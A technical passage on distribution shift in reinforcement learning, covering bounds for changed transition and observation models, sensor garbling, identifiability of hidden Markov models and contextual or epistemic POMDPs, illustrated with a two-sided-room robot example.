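For ε = 0.01, the new formula lowers the bound only from 0.9 to about 0.83. For ε = 0.3, it lowers the bound from 27, which is useless when the maximum is 10, to 7.3. Lobel and Parr prove that no better general bound exists by constructing a case that reaches the new one. In this case, the agent starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and it never leaves that state in training. At test, it moves with probability ε per step to a state that has no reward and no exit.

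A policy that is optimal in one environment falls short of the best policy in the other by at most twice the bound. At ε = 0.01, retraining could therefore recover at most about 1.65.

### A bound for changed observations

Now suppose that T stays the same and O changes to O′, with a largest gap of δ. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the latest reading alone, so in state s it takes action a with probability

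π_O(a|s) = Σₒ O(o|s) π(a|o)

A changed camera alters only the policy's action probabilities in each state, so it has the same effect as keeping the camera and replacing the policy. If the old and new distributions of readings differ by at most δ in total variation distance, the action distributions also differ by at most δ, because applying a fixed rule to the readings cannot increase that distance.

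The rest of the proof resembles the previous one. Moving probability δ from the best action to the worst costs at most δRmax/(1−γ) on each step, and the discounted sum over steps gives

|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ δRmax/(1−γ)²

With the same numbers as before, the limit is 1.0 instead of 0.9. This bound has no factor γ because a wrong action can lose reward immediately, whereas a changed transition affects only later rewards. The bounds are otherwise the same, so they give no reason to think either kind of change is more dangerous.

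The gap in O can greatly overstate the problem. If a lens gives every test image a faint tint, no test image exactly matches a training image. Then δ = 1 and the bound is 100, even if the policy acts almost as before. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) avoids this by directly measuring the change in the action distribution, which is small if the policy is smooth. For example, *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* considers a policy that adds Gaussian noise with fixed standard deviation σ to its network's output, where the output changes by at most L times the change in the observation. By the KL inequality, moving the observation by a distance d then changes the action distribution by at most Ld/(2σ).

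### Policies with memory

If an agent has memory, the effect of changed observations can't be described as replacing its policy with a single rule π′(a|s). One altered reading can influence every later action, so the agent's choice in state s depends on how it reached s.

A different argument treats the hidden state and the agent's whole history as one large state. Each step then draws a next state from T and a reading from O, and the combined draw changes by at most ε + δ. By the simulation lemma, this costs at most γ(ε+δ)Rmax/(1−γ)². The first reading of the episode comes before any transition and can cost a further δRmax/(1−γ). These add up to

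(γε + δ)Rmax/(1−γ)²

This is the sum of the two limits for a memoryless policy, so memory doesn't worsen the guarantee, although it can greatly change what happens in a particular environment. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) separates transition errors from observation errors in the same way, by changing T first and then O. For episodes of fixed length, *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs* (2016) gives a limit that grows with the square of the number of steps.

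### Three shifts of equal size

The two-sided room shows how much these bounds leave undetermined. The weaker switch and the worse camera both have a largest gap of 0.3, because each has a success rate of 0.6 instead of 0.9. A slippery floor, on which "stay" moves the robot to the other side with probability 0.3 instead of 0, has the same largest gap.

At each step, the robot leaves the left with probability p if it is there, and returns from the right with probability q if it is there. As before, it must leave as often as it returns in the long run, so it spends a fraction q/(p+q) of its time on the left.

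| Environment | p | q | Share on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Weaker switch | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Worse camera | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Slipping "stay" | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 | 0.70 |

The weaker switch reduces p and q by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The robot corrects its position more slowly but also makes fewer mistaken moves. The worse camera makes mistaken moves more common and correct ones rarer. The slipping "stay" often carries the robot off the left side even when it has read the camera correctly and chosen the right action.

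Discounting changes the figures slightly because it gives more weight to early steps. If γ = 0.9 and the robot starts on either side with equal probability, its expected return in training is 8.96. This return falls by about 0.2 with the weaker switch, 3.0 with the worse camera and 1.9 with the slipping "stay". The simple bounds give a maximum loss of 30 in every case.

The average gaps (0.054, 0.3 and 0.246) rank the losses correctly here, but no distance can do this reliably, because a distance measures the size of a change and not whether it helps or hurts the policy. Suppose the floor tilts so that "stay" slips from right to left with probability 0.3 but never from left to right. The largest gap is again 0.3, yet the robot's share of time on the left rises slightly, to 0.903.

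### What the best policy could still achieve

These figures describe a frozen policy. A designer deciding whether to retrain the robot or repair the room also needs to know how well the best possible policy would do.

With the worse camera, no policy that relies only on the latest reading can spend more than 60% of its time on the left. A robot with memory can do much better by standing still to collect readings, most of which will eventually show the correct side, and switching sides only when they favour the right. Each time it reaches the left, there is some chance that the readings will favour the left from then on. Eventually this happens and the robot never moves again, so its long-run share of time on the left is 1, as it would be with the original camera.

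Better software can make up for the worse camera in this room, but even a policy with memory can do little about the slipping floor. An agent that always knows which side it is on still leaves the left with probability 0.3 when it chooses to stay, and returns from the right with probability 0.9 when it chooses to switch. It therefore spends 0.9/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.75 of its time on the left. The trained policy already achieves 0.70, so a better policy could add at most 0.05, and any further improvement requires repairing the floor.

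### Garbled and relabelled sensors

The result for the camera is an instance of a general theorem. One sensor is a garbling of another if adding noise to the other's readings would reproduce its readings, where the noise depends on the reading but not on the state:

O′(o′|s) = Σₒ G(o′|o) O(o|s)

The worse camera is a garbling of the original one, because flipping the original reading with probability 0.375 gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.6. An agent with the original camera could flip its own readings like this and then follow any policy designed for the worse camera, so its best result is at least as good as the best result with the worse camera.

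The statistician David Blackwell also proved the converse, which *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) restates. When there are finitely many states and readings, if one sensor is at least as good as another for every decision problem, then the other is a garbling of it. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) applies the comparison to decisions over time and shows that garbling the sensor can never lower the optimal cost of a POMDP or, equivalently, raise its optimal value. This is because a belief based on a garbled reading is an average of the beliefs that the original readings would have produced. An agent that must choose one action for the average cannot do better than one that can choose a separate action for each of those beliefs.

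In general, a change in T can make the best achievable result better or worse, and there is no comparably simple rule for predicting which. Krishnamurthy orders transition probabilities by their optimal cost, but only under further conditions on the costs, transitions and observations.

If the new readings are a one-to-one relabelling of the old ones, each sensor is a garbling of the other and the optimal value stays the same. One example is a mirrored camera, like the one in an example by Wibowo and colleagues. It shows the wrong side with probability 0.9, which is as informative as showing the correct side with probability 0.9. But the trained policy now stays on the right and leaves the left, so its share of time on the left falls from 0.9 to 0.1. This loss is far greater than the one the worse camera causes, even though mirroring destroys no information.

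The theorem has limits that matter for classifying shifts:

- It concerns the best policy for each sensor. A robot with a bad policy can benefit from noise. One that stays when it sees right and switches when it sees left spends 10% of its time on the left with the original camera and 40% with the worse one.
- Many sensors are not comparable. Suppose a new camera never errs when the robot is on the left but errs three times in ten when it is on the right. A "right" reading is now proof, which the old camera could never give, but a "left" reading is less reliable than before. Which camera is better depends on the decision.
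- The noise has to act on the reading. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that scrambling a sensor's input can improve its performance in a particular problem. For instance, knocking a camera so that it points at a doorway instead of a blank wall changes O and may help the agent.
- It applies to a single decision-maker. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which one player guesses the colour of a card aloud and another then guesses. Matching guesses pay $2 each, and otherwise the correct player gets $6 and the other nothing. Players who cannot see the card expect $3 each, because the second chooses the opposite colour. If both can see it, both name the true colour and get $2.

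### Beliefs computed from an outdated model

An agent can use a worse sensor well only if it accounts for the sensor's lower accuracy. Suppose the robot keeps a belief about its position, starts with even odds and sees "left". If it still assumes the training accuracy of 0.9, it assigns probability 0.9 to being on the left. With the worse camera, the correct probability is 0.6. The error is still large after three "left" readings in a row while the robot stays in place, when the outdated model gives 0.999 and the correct probability is 0.77.

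This overconfidence matters most when a mistake carries a large penalty. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for pressing a button when it is on the left and -5 when it is on the right. If the probability that it is on the left is 0.9, pressing the button has an expected reward of 0.4. If the probability is 0.6, the expected reward is -1.4.

An outdated T causes a different kind of error, even if the agent's sensor model is right. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies this case and notes that every prediction step can add a new error. Applying the same prediction step to two beliefs cannot increase the total variation distance between them, but correcting both with a new observation can. Suppose the robot knows that it is on the right and uses the weaker switch. Its outdated model gives a 0.9 probability that it has reached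 the left, when the correct value is 0.6. If the camera then shows left, these probabilities become 0.99 and 0.93, and the error shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.06. If it shows right, they become 0.5 and 0.14, and the error grows to 0.36.

Such errors need not build up forever. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (2015) bounds the belief error uniformly over time when the models of both T and O are wrong, and *On robustness of discrete time optimal filters* (2015) studies the long-run error when the starting distribution is wrong as well. Such guarantees generally require the effect of old errors to fade. In the two-sided room it may not fade, because the training model treats "stay" as perfectly reliable, so an old reading counts as much as a new one.

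The table compares the long-run share of time that two agents spend on the left. One follows the memoryless policy. The other keeps using the training values of T and O, and switches whenever its belief favours the right.

| Environment | Latest reading only | Belief from the training model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Weaker switch | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Worse camera | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
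| Slipping "stay" | 0.70 | 0.50 | At most 0.75 |

With the worse camera, this agent is overconfident but still settles on the left eventually, because most of its readings are correct. With the slipping "stay", it does worse than the policy with no memory. While it chooses "stay", slips move it left and right equally often, so its readings split about evenly and their running total wanders. Whenever the total favours the left by a wide margin, the agent keeps choosing "stay" for a long time, even though it is on the right about half of that time. Over a long enough run, these periods take up nearly all of its time.

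An agent that knew about the slip would trust old readings less. After each "stay", it would put the probability of being on the left at no more than 0.7, so a single "right" reading would make it switch. If it always chose the action most likely to end the step on the left, it would act like the memoryless policy and spend 70% of its time on the left.

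## When the two kinds of change cannot be told apart

In the two-sided room, better software can make up for a worse camera but can do little about a slipping floor, so an engineer needs to know whether T or O has changed before choosing a remedy. At test time, the robot's log contains only actions and readings. Some changes in T give every possible log the same probability as some change in O does. The engineer then cannot tell the two changes apart, however much of this data the robot collects.

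### Swapped motors and a mirrored camera

Suppose the robot has the commands "go left" and "go right" instead of "stay" and "switch". Each command always takes it to the named side, wherever it was before. The robot starts on either side with equal probability, and its camera is correct with probability 0.9. It still earns 1 for each step that ends on the left and still does not see this reward at test time.

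If a technician connects the motors the wrong way round, "go left" takes the robot to the right and "go right" takes it to the left, which changes only T. If the camera's image comes out mirrored instead, it shows the wrong side with probability 0.9, which changes only O.

| | Training | Swapped motors | Mirrored camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first reading is "left" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
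| Probability of "left" after "go left" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "left" after "go right" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward per step if the robot always goes left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward per step if the robot always goes right | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot's side after any command depends only on that command, so the next reading does too. The reading probabilities in the table therefore determine the probability of every log, and they are the same for both faults. We can tell from the log that something has changed, because a "left" reading used to follow "go left" nine times in ten. But we can't tell which fault occurred, even though a policy that always goes left earns 0 per step under one fault and 1 under the other.

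No policy, even one with memory, can guarantee an average reward above 0.5 under both faults. Only "go right" earns a reward when the motors are swapped, and only "go left" does when the camera is mirrored. A policy receives the same readings with the same probabilities under both faults, so it chooses "go left" equally often. Its two average rewards therefore add up to 1, which means at least one of them is 0.5 or less.

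Prior knowledge can help even when the data cannot distinguish the two kinds of change. Suppose an engineer thinks swapped motors are four times as likely as a mirrored camera. Every reading has the same probability under both faults, so by Bayes' rule the odds remain four to one even after a million readings. Always going right then has an expected reward of 0.8 per step, compared with 0.5 without the engineer's estimate.

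### Renaming the hidden states

The two faults give the same logs because one becomes the other when we exchange the names "left" and "right" for the hidden states. More generally, let σ be a one-to-one renaming of the states, and define

T\*(σ(s′)|σ(s),a) = T(s′|s,a), O\*(o|σ(s)) = O(o|s) and μ\*(σ(s)) = μ(s)

The probability of a series of readings, given the actions, is the sum of the probabilities of all the state sequences that could have produced it. Each sequence in the old model has a renamed counterpart in the new one, with the same starting, transition and observation probabilities. The sums are therefore equal, so the log is equally probable under both models and cannot be used to tell them apart.

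The robot receives its reward on the real left side of the room, whatever that side is called in a model. Renaming the sides is therefore more than a change of notation unless the reward function changes with the names. If it doesn't, two models can predict the same readings even though an action that is good under one is bad under the other.

The problem is worse for the original robot, whose commands are "stay" and "switch". Suppose its camera becomes mirrored and it is equally likely to start on either side. Both commands work the same way from either side, so exchanging the names of the sides leaves T unchanged and turns the mirrored camera back into the original one. The log therefore has the same probabilities as in training. The trained policy's long-run reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1 per step, but a detector that uses only the log will raise an alarm just as often as before. The log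 would also be the same if the camera were unchanged and the reward had moved to the right side of the room.

An uneven starting distribution would help the robot distinguish the two kinds of change. If it always started on the left, its first reading would be "left" with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 with the mirrored camera. This difference is useful only if the starting distribution is the same in training and test.

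### Changes that cancel until the agent acts

Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which the starting distribution does change. Before the shift, the agent has a 0.7 chance of starting on the left, and its camera is always correct. The shift lowers that chance to 0.3 and mirrors the camera, so the first reading is still "left" with probability 0.7. But the joint distribution of side and reading is very different, because an agent that sees "left" is now on the right instead of the left.

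They add that the agent's mirrored movements can reveal the change once it acts, but this depends on what the actions do. If the agent has the commands "go left" and "go right", its camera shows the right side after it goes left, which never happened in training. If it can only stay or switch sides, swapping the names of the sides makes the new environment identical to the old one for every series of actions, so acting doesn't reveal the change.

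Acting may reveal that something has changed without revealing which change occurred. The agent that goes left and sees "right" has a changed starting distribution and a changed camera, but its log would be the same if only its motors had been swapped. An engineer who prefers the explanation with the fewest changes would therefore blame the motors and rewire them, even though they work correctly.

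### Equivalent hidden Markov models

Mathematicians studied this problem in hidden Markov models long before anyone applied it to RL agents. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards, in which a hidden state changes at random and each state produces an observation at random. A robot that ignores its camera and follows a fixed rule, such as always staying, is one example. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) defines two such models as equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of observations of any length. It also notes that every model has an equivalent one with more hidden states.

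Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, considered a four-state Markov chain and an observer who sees only whether the chain is in one of the first two states or one of the last two. The two-sided room has this form if the state records both the robot's side and whether the camera works. The observer sees "left" when the robot is on the left with a working camera or on the right with a faulty one, and "right" in the other two states.

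Much more is ambiguous in such a chain than the names of its states. Each of the four states has four transition probabilities that add up to 1, so the chain has twelve free numbers. Gilbert (1959), in a second paper called *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, counted how many such numbers the observations determine. For a chain of this shape with no redundant states, his formulas give at most eight, which leaves at least four undetermined. These can vary within limits, changing how the hidden states follow one another without changing what the observer sees.

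Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, solved the general problem of when two different chains generate the same observed process. Hayashi (2018), in *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model*, restates their condition in a convenient form. For each observation y, let the matrix W_y contain the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing y. We first set aside any differences between hidden distributions that never affect the observations. Two models are then equivalent exactly when an invertible linear map M turns one starting distribution into the other and satisfies

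M W_y = W′_y M for every y

The simplest such map renames the states, which only reorders the entries. Other maps blend several states, provided that the results are still valid probabilities. Hayashi also proves that two models are equivalent if they agree on observed sequences of one particular length, which depends on the models, so checking equivalence does not require comparing infinitely many sequences.

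### Describing an environment without hidden states

If the hidden states cause the ambiguity, one could try to describe the environment without them. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed doing this with "tests", which are sequences of actions and observations such as "stay, see left, switch, see right". A test's prediction is the probability that its observations will occur, in order, if the agent takes its actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose current predictions are enough to calculate the prediction of every other test. In the linear version, each of those other predictions is a weighted sum of the predictions in the set.

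Their main example has five states in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the rightmost state. The observation is 1 if the agent resets when the system is already in the rightmost state, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. The probability drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it continues to fall towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent observations is enough to predict the next one, because the agent may have floated for longer than that. But two predictions are enough: the probability of seeing a 1 after an immediate reset, and the probability of seeing a 1 after one float and then a reset.

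That compact description needs a nonlinear rule for updating the predictions. With linear rules, the example needs five tests. Littman and colleagues proved that any environment a finite POMDP can model has a linear representation with no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has states. But according to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), some environments have a finite linear representation but no POMDP with finitely many states. For those environments, there are no finite T and O to compare.

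The two-sided room shows what this description leaves out. Let p be the robot's current probability of seeing "left" next if it stays. If b is its probability of being on the left now, then p = 0.1 + 0.8b. If it switches instead, the probability of seeing "left" is 0.82 − 0.64b. Eliminating b gives

P("left" after "switch") = 0.9 − 0.8p

This equation contains only actions and readings, and it also holds with the mirrored camera. The weaker switch changes it to 0.6 − 0.2p. The worse camera doesn't change the equation, but it narrows the range of p from 0.1–0.9 to 0.4–0.6. We can therefore use the log to distinguish a weaker switch from a worse camera, but not to detect the mirrored one.

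*Predictive State Representations* (2012) takes the idea further with a "system-dynamics matrix", which lists the prediction of every test after every history. It argues that this matrix "should be viewed as the system itself" and not as a model of it. One could then define a shift as any change in the matrix. This would end arguments about how to choose the hidden state, because the definition doesn't use one. But mirroring the stay-or-switch robot's camera would not count as a shift, even though the robot loses eight-ninths of its reward.

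### Putting the observation into the state

The boundary between T and O can also move when two people agree on everything that happens in the room. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* assumes that whatever the agent observes is part of the state, and notes that this loses no generality. To apply this to any POMDP, let the new state be the pair (s,o). The observation simply copies the second part of the pair, and the new transition probabilities are

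T\*((s′,o′)|(s,o),a) = T(s′|s,a) × O(o′|s′)

The new starting distribution is μ(s) × O(o|s). A change in O now alters both T\* and the starting distribution, while the new observation rule stays fixed.

For example, suppose the robot is on the left and stays there. In training, the next pair is (left, "left") with probability 0.9 and (left, "right") with probability 0.1. With the worse camera, these probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. In the same way, every observation shift is a transition shift in some equivalent model. Whether a definition based only on T counts the worse camera as a shift therefore depends on how the engineer chose the state.

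The rewriting preserves all the information as long as the engineer keeps the two factors of T\* separate. The first factor still describes the floor and the switch, and the second describes the camera. The causal POMDP paper keeps its factors separate by giving each state variable its own transition function, so a sensor fault would alter the function for the sensor's variable. The two kinds of change cannot be told apart when someone estimates T\* as a single table and checks only whether it has changed.

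Conversely, one can turn every transition shift into an observation shift. Let the hidden state be a list of the agent's past actions and a set of random numbers drawn at the start. The transition rule only adds each new action to the list. The observation rule uses the list and the random numbers to simulate the whole room and compute what the agent would see. If the floor becomes slippery, only the simulation changes, and it belongs to the observation rule. Nobody would build such an absurd model, but it would predict every log correctly, so the data can't rule it out. We reject it because we already believe that rooms have floors and cameras.

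A different ambiguity remains even when all the variables are visible. The causal POMDP paper represents a shift as a rule that gives the probability of replacing each outcome of a variable with another. Suppose a fair coin is altered to land heads with probability 0.75. One possible rule keeps every head and turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns half of the heads into tails and all of the tails into heads. Both give 0.75, so comparing how often the coin lands heads before and after the change does not reveal which rule was applied.

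The difference doesn't matter for predicting this coin, but it does matter if the same alteration is applied to another coin. If that coin originally lands heads with probability 0.9, the first rule gives 0.95 and the second gives 0.55. Likewise, an engineer who has measured a fault under one set of conditions may know the new probabilities exactly and still be unable to predict the fault's effect under other conditions.

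### Rewards and trusted sensors

An agent can tell swapped motors from a mirrored camera if it has some information that it knows has not changed. The most direct such information is a visible reward. If the robot goes left once, a reward of 0 means the motors are swapped, and a reward of 1 means the camera is mirrored. The stay-or-switch robot would soon notice that it was earning 0.1 per step instead of 0.9.

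The reward could also have moved. A mirrored camera combined with a reward on the right side gives the same readings and rewards as swapped motors. Confusing the two does not reduce the return, because the same policy is best under both explanations.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, show that observations can leave out information needed to predict rewards. In one example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It earns a reward for each pickup and each delivery. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. The environment has ten hidden states, but five tests are enough to predict every observation. Those tests can't distinguish a loaded agent from an unloaded one, because the load never affects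 what the agent sees.

The best linear approximation of the reward in terms of those tests gives the agent 0.5 for being at either end, whether or not it has a load. Under this approximation, the best plan is to go to one end and stay there. In simulations of 100 steps, a policy computed from it earned 0.6 on the true task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random actions. Baisero and Amato checked 63 small POMDPs, mostly from a standard collection, and found that 8 had rewards that the observations could not fully represent in this way. In the corridor, a broken loading arm would change T without changing any reading, and this change would not be a renaming of states.

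They also point out that an agent often receives rewards in training but not after deployment. In training, the two-sided room's robot could learn from its rewards that staying has an expected reward of (p − 0.1)/0.8, where p is its chance of seeing "left" if it stays. With the mirrored camera, the correct formula is (0.9 − p)/0.8. The robot's predictions about readings are all still right, but the link it learned between readings and rewards is now backwards, and it can discover this only from new rewards.

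Like a visible reward, a trusted sensor can distinguish the two kinds of change, even if it is often wrong. Suppose a pressure plate reports the robot's true side with probability 0.6, and the engineer is sure that the plate has not changed. The robot chooses the action "left" 100 times. The plate should report "left" about 60 times if the camera is mirrored and about 40 times if the motors are swapped. If the plate's errors are independent, going by the majority gives the wrong answer only about 2% of the time. Swapping the names of the sides no longer gives an equally good explanation, because the plate would then have to be wrong more often than right.

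### Chosen actions

Whether two faults can be told apart can depend on how the agent acts. Suppose the stay-or-switch robot always switches, and score each pair of successive readings +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The average score is −0.51 in training. It becomes −0.13 if "switch" works with probability 0.6, or if "switch" is unchanged and the camera's accuracy falls to 0.7. If the robot instead stays still, the average is 0.64 with the weaker switch and 0.16 with the less accurate camera. Staying still doesn't use the "switch" action, so the robot can test its camera that way first and then test "switch".

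This is why the prediction of a test assumes that the agent takes the listed actions whatever happens. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* describes the actions in a test as interventions, not observations. A deployed policy may never carry out the useful tests. The robot's trained policy always switches when it sees "right", so its log contains no case in which it sees "right" and stays. An agent allowed to experiment can fill such gaps by giving up some reward. But for the stay-or-switch robot with a mirrored camera, every experiment gives the same results as in training.

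### Correlation over time

Readings at different times can distinguish a slipping floor from an unreliable camera, even if the robot only ever chooses "stay". Suppose "stay" moves the robot to the other side with probability e, and the camera is correct with probability q. The true side and the reading are each coded as +1 for "left" and −1 for "right".

Each reading is the true side multiplied by +1 if the camera is correct and −1 if it errs, and this multiplier has average 2q − 1. Over k steps, the true side is multiplied by +1 for each step without a slip and −1 for each slip, with average 1 − 2e per step. If slips and camera errors are all independent, the averages multiply. With an even start, the correlation between readings k steps apart is therefore

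(2q − 1)² (1 − 2e)ᵏ

The camera's errors reduce the correlation by the same factor at every time lag. Slips accumulate, so they reduce it more as the lag grows. The table compares a robot that has the original camera and never slips with one that has a better camera but slips about once in ten steps.

| Steps between readings | q = 0.9, e = 0 | q = 0.95, e = 0.105 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
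| 2 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Pairs of neighbouring readings are not enough to tell these robots apart, because with an even start the correlation determines everything about such a pair, and the robots all have the same correlation. Three readings in a row are enough. Dividing the correlation at two steps by the correlation at one step gives 1 − 2e, and (2q − 1)² follows. Because of the square, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.05 give the same result, so the mirrored camera is as hard to detect as before.

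Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove a much more general result. If we know the number of hidden states, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines both the transition and the observation probabilities, up to relabeling the states. The result requires the transition matrix to have full rank, which in this room means that the next side must depend on the current one. It also requires the observation distributions of the different states to be linearly independent, which here means that the camera must behave differently on the two sides.

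The room violates the first condition if e = 0.5 and the second if q = 0.5. In both cases the readings are a series of fair coin flips, so a robot that moves at random with a perfect camera looks the same as one that never moves with a useless camera. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* calls a model generically identifiable if it cannot be identified only in exceptional cases like these, which have probability zero if one picks the parameters at random. But models close to these cases can still be hard to identify in practice. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.49, the correlation at two steps is about 0.00026, and distinguishing it from zero would take more than ten million readings.

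The theorem also assumes that each observation depends only on the current hidden state, so the camera's errors are independent. A real lens can stay dirty for a long time, which makes errors persist. Suppose the floor never slips, but the camera switches between showing the true side and the wrong one with probability 0.1 per step. If the robot is equally likely to start on either side and then stays still, its readings have exactly the same probabilities as those of a robot with a perfect camera and a floor that slips with probability 0.1. This does not contradict the theorem, because the faulty camera adds a second hidden variable, which gives the model four states instead of two.

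A "go left" command could distinguish these explanations if it still worked reliably. After the command, the robot with the perfect camera would always see "left", while the robot with the changing camera would see "right" about half the time.

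## Whether an unfamiliar situation counts as a shift at all

The definitions so far compare a training environment with a test environment, so they assume we know where one environment ends and another begins. We can describe a robot that works in ten rooms as moving between ten environments or as staying in one large environment with ten parts. Under the second description, sending the robot to a different room changes neither T nor O. We face a similar choice when an agent reaches a state it never visited in training, and when an environment changes while the agent is working in it.

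### One environment or a family of environments

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) studies problems in which a hidden "context" determines the transition probabilities and rewards and stays the same for a whole episode. A contextual MDP has a set of contexts, sets of states and actions that all contexts share, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context. The paper's main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. The website's operator can't see a visitor's context and has to infer it from the visitor's clicks.

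*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole family as a single POMDP whose state is the pair (s,c), where c is the context. At the start of each episode, c is drawn with probability p(c), then s is drawn, and c stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect everything except the set of actions. For a self-driving car, it might include the location (which affects the starting distribution), the weather and light (observations), the road surface (transitions) and the destination (reward).

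Suppose the robot in the two-sided room has a perfect camera, and its switch works with probability 0.9 in some episodes and 0.6 in others. The better switch appears in 80% of training episodes but only 20% of test episodes. An engineer who models each switch as a separate environment would say that the robot usually faces different transition probabilities at test. In the combined model, T is the same in training and test because it already includes the probabilities for both switches. Only p(c), which is part of the starting distribution, has changed.

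The combined model also shows how an agent with memory could cope. In training, "switch" works on 84% of first attempts (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6). If the first attempt fails, the probability that the robot has the better switch falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the next attempt works with probability 0.75. After two failures, the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.66. The robot can make the same inference at test, but it needs more evidence because it starts with the wrong p(c). Some loss is unavoidable. Hallak and colleagues point out that an agent loses some reward in every episode before it identifies the context, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

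They nevertheless preferred to keep the MDPs separate. Including the context in the state splits the model into parts with no transitions between them, and they considered a separate transition table for each context more compact. They also avoided assuming a distribution over contexts, because an adversary might choose the contexts. In that case there is no p(c), so we cannot define a shift as a change in p(c).

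### Contexts that never occurred in training

The combined model helps much less if a test context had probability zero in training. Suppose the switch jams at test and never works, but the robot's model includes only switches that work with probability 0.9 or 0.6. After ten failures in a row, the robot favours the 0.6 switch by about 260,000 to 1 and still expects the next attempt to work with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a context with a prior of zero keeps probability zero whatever the robot observes.

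Reweighting the training data fails too, because p_train(c) is zero and the weight p_test(c)/p_train(c) is therefore undefined. We can still define a combined model in which T stays the same, but we have to choose the jammed switch's probabilities without evidence from training. T is then unchanged, but we can't infer from this how the robot will perform.

Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct families of environments in which an agent cannot perform well in new contexts without strong prior knowledge of them. Researchers therefore need some further assumption. They might assume, for example, that a few underlying states generate all the images an agent sees, so that it can ignore irrelevant details. They also often assume that the training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

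Whether an unfamiliar situation counts as a shift depends on what we call the training distribution. Procgen is a set of video games with procedurally generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full distribution. If a game had a million levels, the total variation distance between the 200 training levels and the full set would be 0.9998, where the maximum is 1. Yet Kirk and colleagues classify this test as having no distributional shift, because the 200 levels are a random sample from the full set.

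In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) distinguish out-of-sample errors from out-of-distribution errors. An agent makes the first kind because it has seen too few draws from a distribution, and the second because the test draws come from a different distribution.

Whether randomness is part of one environment or a context that separates several can be a matter of choice. Suppose a simulator's only randomness is its starting state, and an agent succeeds on its training random seeds but fails on others. If we treat each seed as a separate, deterministic environment, the agent has failed to generalise to new environments. If we treat all the seeds as a single random environment, it has failed to learn the only environment it had. Irpan and Song accept that this choice may be subjective. Kirk and colleagues do not count random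 seeds as contexts by default, because nobody can control real-world randomness in this way.

### Information hidden by limited training

An agent may face a kind of problem at test that it did not have in training, even when the test contexts come from the training distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through every enclosure's windows, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure.

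The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so following the map earns more reward than peeking there. But if it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, peeking is better in new zoos. The task is fully observed in the usual sense, because the map contains everything the robot needs. But the robot has not seen enough maps to read a new one reliably, so the location of the otters is partly hidden from it.

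Ghosh and colleagues describe this situation with an "epistemic POMDP", where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would remove. Let D be the training data and P(M|D) the probability that M is the true MDP given that data. Each episode begins by drawing an M from P(M|D). The state is the pair (M,s), but the agent observes only s. M stays the same until the episode ends:

T((M′,s′)|(M,s),a) = T_M(s′|s,a) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise

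M acts as a hidden context, but it may describe a whole family of contexts, including ones the agent has never encountered. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return at test equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP if the true MDP is drawn from the prior used to calculate P(M|D). The best policy for this POMDP is therefore the best one for the unknown test environment, given the training data.

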